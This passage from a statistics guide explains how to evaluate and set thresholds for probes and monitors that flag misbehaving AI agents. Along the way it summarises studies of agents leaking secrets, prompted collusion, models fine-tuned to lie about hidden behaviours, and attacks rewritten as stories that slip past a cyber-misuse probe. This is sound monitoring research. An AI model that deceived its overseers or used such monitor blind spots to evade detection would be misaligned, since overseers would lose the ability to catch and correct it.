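Medical researchers have argued about this choice for data with several records per patient. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb et al., 2017) recommends splitting by patient because a diagnostic tool will be used on patients it has never seen. By the same reasoning, a monitor for one company's nightly maintenance job could reasonably be tested on new runs of that job. A monitor for a general coding agent needs at least a test on new tasks.

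Raghav trained each probe on five scenarios, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until every scenario had been left out once. Reruns and variants of one episode stayed together. For Qwen3-32B, the probe that reads the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.96 at picking out the call that leaks the secret. Its AUROC was 0.98 on separately collected episodes, but those used the same six scenarios. All six scenarios also follow one template, in which the agent reads a configuration file and writes a status report, so even the 0.96 is weak evidence of how well the probe would work on agents doing other kinds of work.

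Leaving out a scenario doesn't remove every shortcut. In Raghav's data, leaks tend to come in early rounds, so a score that fell with each round would do well in an unseen scenario too. Raghav therefore compared each leaking call only with non-leaking calls from the same scenario and round, so that a score that depends only on scenario and round gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The reported AUROC averages these comparisons, weighting each group of calls from the same scenario and round by its number of leaking calls.

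A scenario and its translation are also related cases, which is easy to miss. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves out one of eight scenario types at a time and runs its Chinese and English data separately, so a probe never trains on a translation of a test scenario.

Grouping by task does not remove every shortcut. In Zavrak's main dataset, the benign sessions come from eight language models, while all the attacks target one. A detector could get part of its score by recognising that model, and a split by task would not reveal this. Little similarly warns in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that splitting by patient leaves an important problem unsolved.

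A grouped split can also be unrepresentative when there are few groups. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three blood samples each, notes that the animals in the training and test sets may differ systematically. It recommends reporting both kinds of split, because splitting by sample overestimates performance and splitting by animal underestimates it. Reporting both also seems sensible for small agent datasets, provided the grouped result is the main one reported for any claim about new tasks.

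*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), which tests a data-analysis agent, had this problem with its 16 ambiguous test questions. They came from only two template families, and every family that would have tested the agent's main way of handling ambiguity was in the development data. The paper also reports that five phrases in the agent's hand-written vocabulary could only have come from the test questions. A grouped split can't prevent this kind of leakage, because it comes through a developer who has read the test set.

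### A collusion probe on unseen scenarios

A small, informal write-up from 2026 compared the two kinds of split for a probe meant to detect collusion between agents. The team used 200 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, half of which told the model to collude. They trained a separate linear probe on the last-token activations at each of nine layers.

Under ordinary cross-validation, where prompts from one scenario could appear in both the training and test sets, AUROC ranged from about 0.60 to 0.66. When the team held out whole scenarios for testing, it fell to roughly 0.55 to 0.60, although two layers still reached about 0.62. AUROC dropped at eight of the nine layers, by at most 0.06.

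The team suggests that ordinary cross-validation may overstate how reliable such probes are. The drop in AUROC fits that explanation, but the evidence is weak. Each held-out scenario had only four prompts, two of each kind, so its AUROC could only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The standard deviation across scenarios was between 0.33 and 0.37, compared with 0.32 for random scores. With 50 scenarios, the standard error of the mean is about 0.05, roughly as large as the drop. The two AUROCs also measure slightly different things, since the ordinary one pools prompts from all scenarios and the held-out one averages comparisons within each scenario.

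Each scenario also contained equal numbers of honest and colluding prompts, so recognising the scenario alone would not have helped the probe. It could still have learned cues tied to the scenario, such as the name of the option the colluding agent was told to promote. A classifier that used only the words of the system prompts separated the two classes clearly. The labels also reflect what the model was told to do, whether or not it then colluded, so the study is a poor guide to detecting actual collusion.

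### The design effect

Suppose the evaluator has dealt with leakage and wants a confidence interval for the step FPR. The usual formula for the standard error is √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance of one observation and n is the number of observations. When observations are correlated, this formula underestimates the standard error.

Take k trajectories with m harmless steps each, and let ρ be the correlation between two steps of one trajectory, known as the intra-cluster correlation. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances. One trajectory has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the variance of its mean is:

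[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Averaging over k independent trajectories divides this by k:

variance of the overall mean = (σ² / km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for km independent steps, and the second is the design effect. Dividing the number of steps by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

With 20 trajectories of 50 steps and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 1,000 steps carry about as much information as 64 independent ones. If the measured FPR is 5%, the usual standard error is 0.7 percentage points and the corrected one is 2.7 points. The usual 95% interval runs from 3.6% to 6.4%, while the corrected margin is 5.4 points either way, which is larger than the estimate.

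Longer trajectories barely increase the effective sample size, which can't exceed k/ρ (67 here) however large m becomes. Spreading the same 1,000 steps over 100 trajectories of ten steps would raise the effective sample size to 270, if ρ stayed the same.

The same rule applies to repeated runs of one task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which each question has its own chance of a correct answer, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Answering each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and answering it six times reduces it by five-ninths, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. In this section's notation, ρ is 1/3. Running 100 tasks any number of times is therefore no more informative than running 300 different tasks once each.

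The design effect applies to averages, such as an FPR, a TPR or a mean score. For AUROC it is only a rough guide, because AUROC compares cases from different trajectories and one trajectory can contain both positives and negatives.

### Clustered standard errors

Real trajectories vary in length, and nobody knows ρ in advance. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which handles both. For a rate, the evaluator subtracts the overall rate from each 0 or 1, adds up the results within each cluster, and squares each cluster's total:

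standard error = √(sum of squared cluster totals) / n

Suppose four harmless trajectories, each ten steps long, have 4, 0, 0 and 0 false alarms. The overall FPR is 10%, or an average of one false alarm per trajectory, and the trajectories differ from that average by 3, −1, −1 and −1. The squares of these differences sum to 12, so the clustered standard error is √12/40, or 8.7 percentage points. Treating the 40 steps as independent would give a standard error of 4.7 percentage points.

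The ratio of the two errors, squared, estimates the design effect. Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three ordinary benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of clustered to usual error | Implied effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (translated maths problems) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |
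| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has barely a third as many questions as DROP, but nearly three times the effective sample size. For MGSM, with ten versions of each problem, the ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28. None of these benchmarks involves agents, so an evaluator has to use the agent data to estimate ρ for probe scores on agent steps. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements clustered and paired analyses for language-model evaluations.

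### The cluster bootstrap

Few simple formulas exist for measures such as the TPR at 1% FPR. The bootstrap avoids the need for one by drawing many new samples from the test data and recording how much the measure varies. An ordinary bootstrap draws single steps, which breaks up the trajectories and loses the correlation. The cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters:

1. List the K clusters in the test set, for example K tasks, each with all its trajectories and steps.
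2. Draw K clusters at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Combine all the cases from the drawn clusters, including a cluster twice if it was drawn twice.
4. Calculate the measure on this sample.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results form a 95% interval.

If the threshold came from a calibration set, it stays fixed in every sample. If the evaluator reports the TPR at a 1% FPR on the test set itself, they have to find the threshold again in step 4 for each sample, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the threshold.

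Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, tested how often such intervals contain the true AUROC. They simulated 2,000 datasets per setting, each with six blood test samples from each of 100 pigs. In the results below, each pig was either infected or healthy throughout, and the true AUROC was 0.911. A valid 95% interval should contain that value about 95% of the time.

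| Correlation within a pig (ρ) | Ordinary bootstrap | Cluster bootstrap | Hierarchical bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93.6% | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| 0.45 | 75.1% | 93.7% | 95.2% |
| 0.98 | 55.2% | 94.3% | 94.6% |

The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the observations within each drawn pig. It is too conservative when the correlation is low, and Pang and colleagues suggest that the cluster bootstrap may be preferable because it is simpler and more precise.

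Their results also show how well the design effect predicts the width of AUROC intervals. With ρ = 0.45 and six samples per pig, it predicts intervals 1.80 times as wide as those that ignore clustering, while the cluster bootstrap's intervals were 1.66 times as wide. The bootstrap ratio was only 1.46 in a second set of simulations, in which infected pigs also contributed one sample from before infection. When a cluster contains both classes, a shift that raises all its scores affects positives and negatives alike, so part of the effect on AUROC cancels out. Agent trajectories often contain both classes, since most steps of a bad trajectory are harmless.

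The bootstrap can fail when positives or alarms are scarce. If only three of 100 tasks contain positives, about 5% of bootstrap samples will contain none, which leaves AUROC undefined for those samples. When every cluster belongs wholly to one class, the evaluator can avoid this by resampling positive and negative clusters separately. If the monitor raised no false alarms in the test, no bootstrap sample will contain any, and the interval for the false-positive rate will run from 0% to 0%. Exact intervals for independent units, covered later, solve that problem.

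### Comparing two monitors on the same clusters

A hard task usually lowers the performance of both monitors. Comparing their separate confidence intervals ignores this and can hide a real difference. The paired bootstrap draws one set of clusters, calculates the measure for both monitors on it, and records the difference. Repeating this gives a confidence interval for the difference.

Gao used 5,000 paired samples to test whether adding activations to a text-based monitor helped. On a benchmark of high-stakes inputs, the clusters were medical specialties. At thresholds set for a 5% FPR limit, the combined monitor's TPR was 26 points higher than the text-based monitor's (interval 15 to 43). At the 10% limit, it was 8 points higher (interval −2 to 22). The thresholds were fixed in advance and the realized FPRs differed slightly, so the monitors weren't compared at exactly equal FPR.

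### Obuchowski's variance for AUROC

In 1997, Obuchowski derived a formula for the variance of AUROC on clustered data by extending the standard method of DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, which assumes independent cases. In her simulations, tests that assumed independence rejected the null hypothesis of no difference too often when cases within a cluster were correlated.

Let A be the AUROC, M and N the total numbers of positives and negatives, and mᵢ and nᵢ the numbers in cluster i. For each positive, calculate the share of all negatives that it outscores, with ties counting half. Add these shares up within cluster i and subtract mᵢA to get xᵢ. For each negative, calculate the share of all positives that outscore it, add these up and subtract nᵢA to get yᵢ. The variance, as implemented in *R/doAUCcluster.R*, is:

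variance = (I₁₀ / (I₁₀ − 1)) × Σxᵢ² / M² + (I₀₁ / (I₀₁ − 1)) × Σyᵢ² / N² + 2 × (I / (I − 1)) × Σxᵢyᵢ / (MN)

Here I is the number of clusters, I₁₀ the number with at least one positive and I₀₁ the number with at least one negative. The last term accounts for clusters that contain both classes. It is negative when such clusters tend to have high scores in both classes, which is the cancelling effect in the pig simulations.

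The four trajectories used earlier to compare step and trajectory counts have a step-level AUROC of 0.93. The three terms are 0.0051, 0.0017 and 0.0034, so the standard error is √0.0102, or 0.10. The method for independent cases gives 0.09. Neither standard error is trustworthy with only two positive steps, but the example is small enough to check by hand.

Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* works through an example in which two readers judged 65 arteries from 36 patients. Their AUROCs were 0.984 and 0.985, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.010. The paired standard error of the difference was 0.007. Treating the two readers' results as unrelated would double it to about 0.015. The formula's usual interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, so it can extend past 1, the highest possible AUROC. The first reader's interval runs from 0.963 to 1.005. An interval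 taken from bootstrap percentiles can't go above 1.

### Nested runs and very few clusters

Scoring each trajectory once removes the correlation between its steps, but ten trajectories of the same task are still related, so clustering by trajectory would make the confidence interval too narrow.

Suppose the 20 trajectories in the earlier example come from only four tasks, with five runs each. Two steps of the same trajectory have a correlation of 0.3, and two steps from different runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.1. For each step, there are 49 other steps in its own run and 200 in the other runs of its task, so the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 + 200 × 0.1 = 35.7. The effective sample size falls from 64 to 28. The correlation between runs is smaller than the correlation within a run, but it adds more to the design effect because it applies to about four times as many pairs.

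It is safest to resample at the highest level where the evaluator wants to generalise to new cases. If the claim is about new tasks, the clusters are tasks, and each drawn task keeps all its runs and steps. If the tasks come from templates and the claim covers new templates, the clusters are templates. Raghav resampled groups of related episodes, so those intervals describe new episodes in the same six scenarios and don't include the uncertainty about a new scenario.

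Grouping steps at a high level can leave very few clusters. In Gao's test of browser agents, 173 valid runs produced 2,237 scored steps, but the negatives came from only 28 templates. Adding activations raised AUROC by 0.02, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.06 when Gao resampled templates. Resampling steps would probably have given a narrower interval, but it would have applied only to more steps from the same templates.

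With five clusters, the bootstrap has only 126 distinct samples, and it underestimates the standard error of a simple average by about 11%. An alternative is to calculate one rate per cluster and use a t-distribution, which allows for the small number of clusters. Suppose five tasks have FPRs of 0%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 6%. Their mean is 2%, with a standard error of 1.05 points. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the margin is 2.9 points and the FPR could plausibly be as high as 4.9%. This interval is approximate because the method assumes that the rates are roughly normally distributed, and here one task accounts for most of the false alarms.

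With three or four clusters, reporting each cluster's result is better than relying on any interval. Readers can then see which task has the 6% rate. The evaluator's next runs should use new tasks, since more runs of the same five would mostly measure those five more precisely.

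## Rules for choosing the threshold

An operator can choose a threshold by several rules, which can produce very different monitors from the same scores. To compare them, suppose that trajectory scores in the running example are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless trajectories and 3.17 for bad ones. The AUROC is then 0.99, and a threshold of 2.33 gives the TPR of 80% and FPR of 1% used so far.

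| Rule | Threshold | Caught per day (of 100) | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.5, probe trained on balanced data | 1.58 | 94 | 5,650 | 1.6% |
| Probability above 0.5, corrected for the base rate | 3.76 | 28 | 8 | 77% |
| Youden's index | 1.58 | 94 | 5,650 | 1.6% |
| Least expected cost, if a miss costs 500 false alarms | 1.80 | 91 | 3,570 | 2.5% |
| Least expected cost, if a miss costs 50 false alarms | 2.53 | 74 | 570 | 11.5% |
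| Budget of 1% of harmless trajectories | 2.33 | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| Budget of 240 alarms a day | 2.91 | 60 | 180 | 25% |

Another option is to set two thresholds and send the cases between them to a more expensive monitor.

### The default of 0.5 and Youden's index

Many classifiers raise an alarm when their estimated probability of misbehaviour exceeds 0.5. If a logistic-regression probe trains on equal numbers of good and bad trajectories and fits them well, its output is 0.5 at the score equally common in both classes. That threshold does not adjust for the 999 harmless trajectories for every bad one. It produces about 5,650 false alarms a day, and reading all the alarms would take about 480 hours.

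Correcting the probabilities for the base rate moves the threshold to 3.76. The monitor then raises an alarm only when misbehaviour is more likely than not, which maximises accuracy but misses 72 of the 100 bad trajectories. So a cut-off of 0.5 can produce thousands of false alarms or almost no alarms, depending on the share of positives in the training data.

Youden's index is TPR − FPR, and the rule picks the threshold that maximises it. On the ROC plot, this is the point where the curve is furthest above the diagonal for a random monitor. The same threshold maximises balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and the share of negatives that raise no alarm. At this point, a small change in the threshold changes the TPR and FPR by the same amount, so the score there is again equally common in both classes. This is why Youden's index and the balanced default agree in the table.

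Even a good probe can have a high FPR at Youden's threshold. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, the FPR there is 12% for an AUROC of 0.95 and 5% for an AUROC of 0.99. These rates may suit a first filter that uses little compute, but they are usually far too high if a person must review every alarm. Youden's index fits best when the two classes are about equally common and both kinds of error are about equally serious.

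The choice of rule matters less when the classes barely overlap. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate answers in arithmetic problems and trained linear probes to detect them. They set thresholds by cross-validation, scoring each example with a probe that had not trained on it. On one Qwen model, Youden's threshold was 0.595, just above the 99th percentile of scores on clean problems (0.584), so Youden's rule also kept the FPR at or below about 1% on those scores.

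This is weak evidence for using Youden's index for misbehaviour probes. The probes tested had AUROCs above 0.98, far higher than those of most misbehaviour probes. At Youden's threshold they flagged 96–100% of the runs with planted errors, but Goel and colleagues don't report the FPR at either threshold. Their accuracy figures are also consistent with a set of only 86 clean problems. If the thresholds came from the same set, the 99th percentile was close to the highest clean score.

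### Least expected cost

Both of those rules imply a view about the relative cost of errors, which an operator can instead state openly. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the extra cost of missing a bad trajectory instead of catching it. With a base rate of π, the expected cost per trajectory is:

π × (1 − TPR) × C_FN + (1 − π) × FPR × C_FP

For a single trajectory with score s, raising an alarm saves C_FN if the trajectory is bad and wastes C_FP if it is harmless. The alarm is worthwhile if the odds of misbehaviour at that score exceed C_FP/C_FN. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the prior odds, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio LR(s), which is how common the score is among positives divided by how common it is among negatives. So the cheapest policy is to raise an alarm when:

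LR(s) > ((1 − π) / π) × (C_FP / C_FN)

This likelihood ratio is for a single score, and it equals the slope of the ROC curve at the threshold set to that score. The TPR/FPR ratio used earlier to calculate precision instead covers every score above the threshold.

Suppose a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, which take about 42 hours to review. The required ratio is then 999/500, or about 2, which a trajectory reaches at a score of 1.80, so the threshold is 1.80. If a miss is only as bad as 50 false alarms, the required ratio is about 20 and the threshold rises to 2.53.

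The formula also gives how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, for the other rules to choose the best threshold. Youden's threshold has a likelihood ratio of 1, so at a base rate of 0.1% it is best only if a miss is as bad as 999 false alarms, which take 83 hours to review. That may be reasonable for serious sabotage, but the rule gives the same threshold for trivial misbehaviour. A corrected probability of 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 999, so that threshold is best only if a miss is no worse than one false alarm.

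A single threshold is optimal only if higher scores are always stronger evidence of misbehaviour. This condition fails for one of the three probes compared earlier with an AUROC of 0.95, the one with tightly clustered positives. Its likelihood ratio rises to about 19 at a score of 2.45 and then falls, because almost all of the very highest scores come from harmless cases. At a base rate of 0.1%, no score from that probe justifies an alarm if a miss is less than about 52 times as bad as a false alarm.

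The main difficulty with this rule is finding its inputs. Operators rarely know the base rate, and estimating the harm from an act of sabotage is partly guesswork. It therefore makes sense to calculate the threshold for several plausible values of each. If the threshold barely changes, errors in these estimates matter little.

### Weighted errors in the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues used a version of the least-cost rule for their cyber-misuse probes, choosing the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for the FPR on ordinary harmless prompts, 2 for the FPR on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and 5 for the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of attacks missed.

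The paper describes a validation set that contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The threshold therefore minimised 50 × FPR + 5 × FNR, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10. In the running example, these weights give almost the same threshold as a 1% FPR and make one miss count as much as about 100 false alarms. If only one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, the same weights would make one miss count as much as about 10,000 false alarms, because they apply to error rates and don't account for the base rate.

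The test data covered more kinds of traffic, and the researchers reported an error rate for each. The table compares their selected probe under two sets of weights with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to judge the same inputs:

| Kind of traffic | Probe, FNR weight 5 | Probe, FNR weight 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless traffic flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
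| Very long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Security questions | 6.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations over several turns | 11.5% | 1.6% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 39.4% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories by a model | 42.5% | 69.6% | 20.7% |

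With an FNR weight of 5, the probe's overall weighted error was 2.64%, but it missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, about five times its miss rate on ordinary short ones. The validation data contained no rewritten attacks, so they could not influence the choice of threshold.

The weights also affect which monitor has the lower weighted error. With an FNR weight of 5, Flash's weighted error was 2.04%, lower than the probe's. With a weight of 1, the probe's was lower, at 0.88% compared with 1.32% for Flash. Flash is a prompted model that only answers yes or no, so its individual error rates are the same under either set of weights, while the probe's threshold can be chosen separately for each.

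Kramár and colleagues started with a weight of 1 and changed it once, because the probes were missing too many attacks. They also tried strict limits on the FPR, but found the results confusing because small changes in a probe could change the measure sharply. An evaluator who uses weights should also publish the separate error rates, so that readers with different priorities can apply their own weights.

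### An alarm budget

Operators often have a better idea of how many alarms their reviewers can handle than of how much harm a missed detection would do. If reviewers have 20 hours a day in total and spend five minutes on each alarm, they can read 240 alarms a day. The operator can then set the threshold without labels, by taking a large sample of recent trajectories and finding the score that 240 in every 100,000 exceed. In the running example, this threshold gives 60 true alarms and 180 false ones, an FPR of 0.18%.

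With a labelled calibration set, the operator can instead limit the FPR directly. For a limit of 1%, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores of harmless trajectories. A percentile estimated from a small sample can be far from the true value, so a certified threshold, discussed in the next section, adds a margin for this error.

Budget rules are practical when misbehaviour is rare because they don't require positive examples, so an operator can set the threshold before anyone has seen the misbehaviour. But they don't account for how much the monitor catches, so a useless probe can meet the budget as easily as a good one. Measuring the TPR still requires positive examples.

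The least-cost formula can show whether the review budget is sensible. At the threshold of 2.91, the likelihood ratio is about 67, so a trajectory with that score has odds of 67 to 999 of being bad, or about one chance in 16. An operator who reviews nothing below this threshold is treating a miss as about as bad as 15 false alarms, or 75 minutes of review. If a miss is much worse than that, hiring more reviewers would be cheaper.

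### Sending uncertain cases to a second monitor

A cascade uses two thresholds. The probe clears cases below the lower one and raises an alarm on cases above the upper one. A monitor that uses more compute, usually a language model, decides the cases in between.

Costs can set these thresholds too. Let p be the probability of misbehaviour given the probe's score, and c the cost of consulting the second monitor. Suppose for simplicity that the second monitor makes no mistakes. Clearing the case then has an expected cost of p × C_FN, raising an alarm costs (1 − p) × C_FP, and consulting costs c. The cheapest policy is:

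- clear the case if p < c/C_FN
- raise an alarm if p > 1 − c/C_FP
- consult the second monitor otherwise

In the running example, suppose a false alarm is 50 times as bad as a consultation, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The lower limit is then a 0.02% probability of misbehaviour, or a score of 1.08. The upper limit is 98%, or a score of about 5, which only about three bad trajectories a day reach. When misbehaviour is this rare, the upper threshold hardly matters, because even a very high score leaves considerable doubt.

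The second monitor would check about 14% of all trajectories. If it catches 90% of the bad ones it receives and flags 2% of the harmless ones, the cascade catches about 89 bad trajectories a day with 280 false alarms, compared with 80 caught and 999 false alarms for the probe alone. This assumes that the second monitor's errors are unrelated to the probe's scores. If both monitors tend to flag the same harmless cases, the improvement will be smaller. The cascade also can't catch bad trajectories that the probe clears, so the probe needs a high TPR at the lower threshold.

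Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way. In the paper's main figure, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone and sent about 8% of cases to Flash. An appendix puts that share at about 3% for what it describes as the same operating point. The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean sending about 2% of cases to Flash, presumably with a different pair of thresholds.

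These shares all come from a test set with many attacks and difficult prompts. On live traffic, the share would depend on how many ordinary prompts score between the two thresholds.

To find good pairs of thresholds, the researchers sorted cases by probe score and started by sending every case to the language model. They then calculated how much the error would change if the probe instead cleared the lowest-scoring cases or flagged the highest-scoring ones. The two ends don't affect each other, so the algorithm can repeatedly choose whichever step adds the least error per saved call. This gives a lower error for the same number of language model calls than the simpler method they also describe, which uses a band of equal width on each side of a single threshold.

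Some budgets fall between two available pairs. An operator could meet such a budget by choosing between the two pairs at random for each case, but an attacker could then resubmit a request until it gets through. An operator who instead chooses the pair with the lowest error doesn't need to randomize.

The evidence for the cascade's advantage is tentative. The confidence intervals for most settings overlap, and the researchers produced the published curves by trying thresholds on the test data. They argue that this is unlikely to be a problem because they varied only one parameter. Even so, a cascade with thresholds fixed in advance might do worse than the curves show.

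### The probe's potential and the monitor's performance

An evaluator who reads the TPR at 1% FPR off the test set's ROC curve uses the test labels to choose the threshold. The result is the TPR the probe could reach with the ideal threshold for that test set, which is useful for comparing probes. A monitor's performance is the TPR and realized FPR it gets on the test set with a threshold chosen on the calibration set. If the realized FPR is 3% instead of 1%, a high TPR may be due as much to the loose threshold as to the probe.

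Choosing Youden's threshold on the test set also directly inflates the result, because the rule picks the threshold that maximizes TPR − FPR on the same cases used to measure performance. Suppose a useless probe gives random scores to 50 positives and 50 negatives. Its TPR − FPR averages zero at a threshold fixed in advance, but 0.12 at the best threshold for those 100 cases. Its balanced accuracy then appears to be 56% instead of 50%.

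A fixed threshold doesn't help if the evaluator has used the test data to choose the probe. Before seeing any test results, the evaluator also has to settle:

- the layer that supplies the activations
- the rule that combines token or step scores
- the random seed that sets the probe's starting weights
- the probe's architecture and training settings

Trying 40 layers with five combining rules and ten seeds gives 2,000 candidates, and the best test result among them will be partly due to luck. Evaluators can instead choose among the candidates using validation data separate from the test set. The final threshold should come from calibration data not used to choose the probe, because the selected probe may perform unusually well on the validation data.

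In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds and chose the seed with the lowest validation loss. Averaged over the ten designs they compared, the weighted test error was 4.9% for the median seed, 4.1% for the seed chosen on validation data and 2.8% for the best seed on the test data. Reporting the best test seed would have made the error look about a third lower than it was for the seed chosen on validation data.

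For one design, a linear probe with an exponential moving average, the seed chosen on validation data had a test error of 8.6%, slightly worse than the median seed's 8.4%. The best seed's test error was 4.7%. The validation data differed from the test data, so validation results were only a rough guide to test error. Choosing a seed on validation data can therefore miss the best probe, but it makes the reported error more realistic for an operator whose traffic will also differ from the validation data.

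### A percentile over the wrong unit

A small mistake in calibration can change a paper's main result. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute re-implemented the deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The probe scores each token of a response, and the mean of those scores is the response's score. The published method sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless responses exceed it.

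Cooney and colleagues found that the released code instead pooled the token scores from all the calibration responses and took their 99th percentile. They could reproduce the original performance only by copying this step. When they took the 99th percentile of each response's mean score, the TPR on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

A lower TPR on the same scores means the corrected threshold was higher, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of the harmless calibration responses. The correction does not affect the probe's AUROC.

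The paper doesn't explain why the two percentiles differed, and in general either can be higher. If token scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their 99th percentile is 2.33. The mean of 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the 99th percentile of the response means is 0.23. A pooled threshold would then be much too high, and longer responses would widen the gap.

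Differences in length can also push the pooled threshold too low, because a long response contributes more tokens to the pool than a short one. Suppose that every token in a response has the same score, either 0 or 3, and that there are 1,000 harmless responses:

| High-scoring responses | Other responses | 99th percentile of tokens | 99th percentile of response means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, with 10 tokens each | 980, with 1,000 tokens each | 0 | 3 |
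| 5, with 5,000 tokens each | 995, with 200 tokens each | 3 | 0 |

When the high-scoring responses are short, they make up 2% of responses but only 0.02% of tokens, so a threshold just above the pooled percentile would flag all 20 of them, twice as many as intended. The pooled threshold is too high when the high-scoring responses are long, because they then make up 11% of tokens but only 0.5% of responses.

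The simplest safeguard is to apply the finished monitor to the calibration set and count the alarms. If the target is 1% and the set has 1,000 responses, about ten should raise an alarm. This check should calculate scores exactly as the live monitor does.

### Thresholds from ordinary chat on models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues then tested how well such thresholds work on more difficult cases. They compared three trained detectors:

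- the Apollo probe, their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe
- Did-You-Lie, a new probe that reads the activations when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied
- a classifier that uses the probabilities a model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions

For all three, the researchers set the threshold so that 1% of responses in Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and replies, would raise an alarm. They then tested the detectors on models prompted to lie about trivia and on 13 models fine-tuned to hide a behaviour. One hidden behaviour was to treat the user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning reflected the truth.

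| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the two probes have the same median AUROC but very different median balanced accuracies. If both classes had normally distributed scores with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. Did-You-Lie comes close to that, while the Apollo probe is barely above chance. The Apollo probe's threshold was probably poorly placed for these models, although its scores still contained some information about lying.

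A better threshold alone would not restore the original performance, because AUROC also fell for all three detectors. Fine-tuning may not explain every drop. When the researchers prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, without any fine-tuning, the Apollo and unrelated-questions detectors still performed close to chance. Did-You-Lie kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, so its drop on the fine-tuned one more likely comes from the fine-tuning.

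A language model that read the subject's reasoning did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The researchers point out that the test favours this method because they selected the cases using the same reasoning.

### When acting on alarms does harm

None of the rules so far accounts for how the operator must respond to an alarm. If the monitor interrupts the agent automatically, a false alarm can ruin a task that was going well, and even when the alarm is correct, there may be no way to fix the problem.

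Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this with a small language model as a critic. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agent runs to predict whether a run would fail its task. On tasks it had not seen, it had an AUROC of 0.94. When it estimated the probability of failure at above 0.6, the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again, up to three times per task. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed:

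| Benchmark | Agent | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several sources) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% |
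| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.8% |

To explain the results, Vasudev and colleagues compare each task with and without the critic. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without it, r the share of those failures that it rescues, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is:

change = p × r − (1 − p) × d

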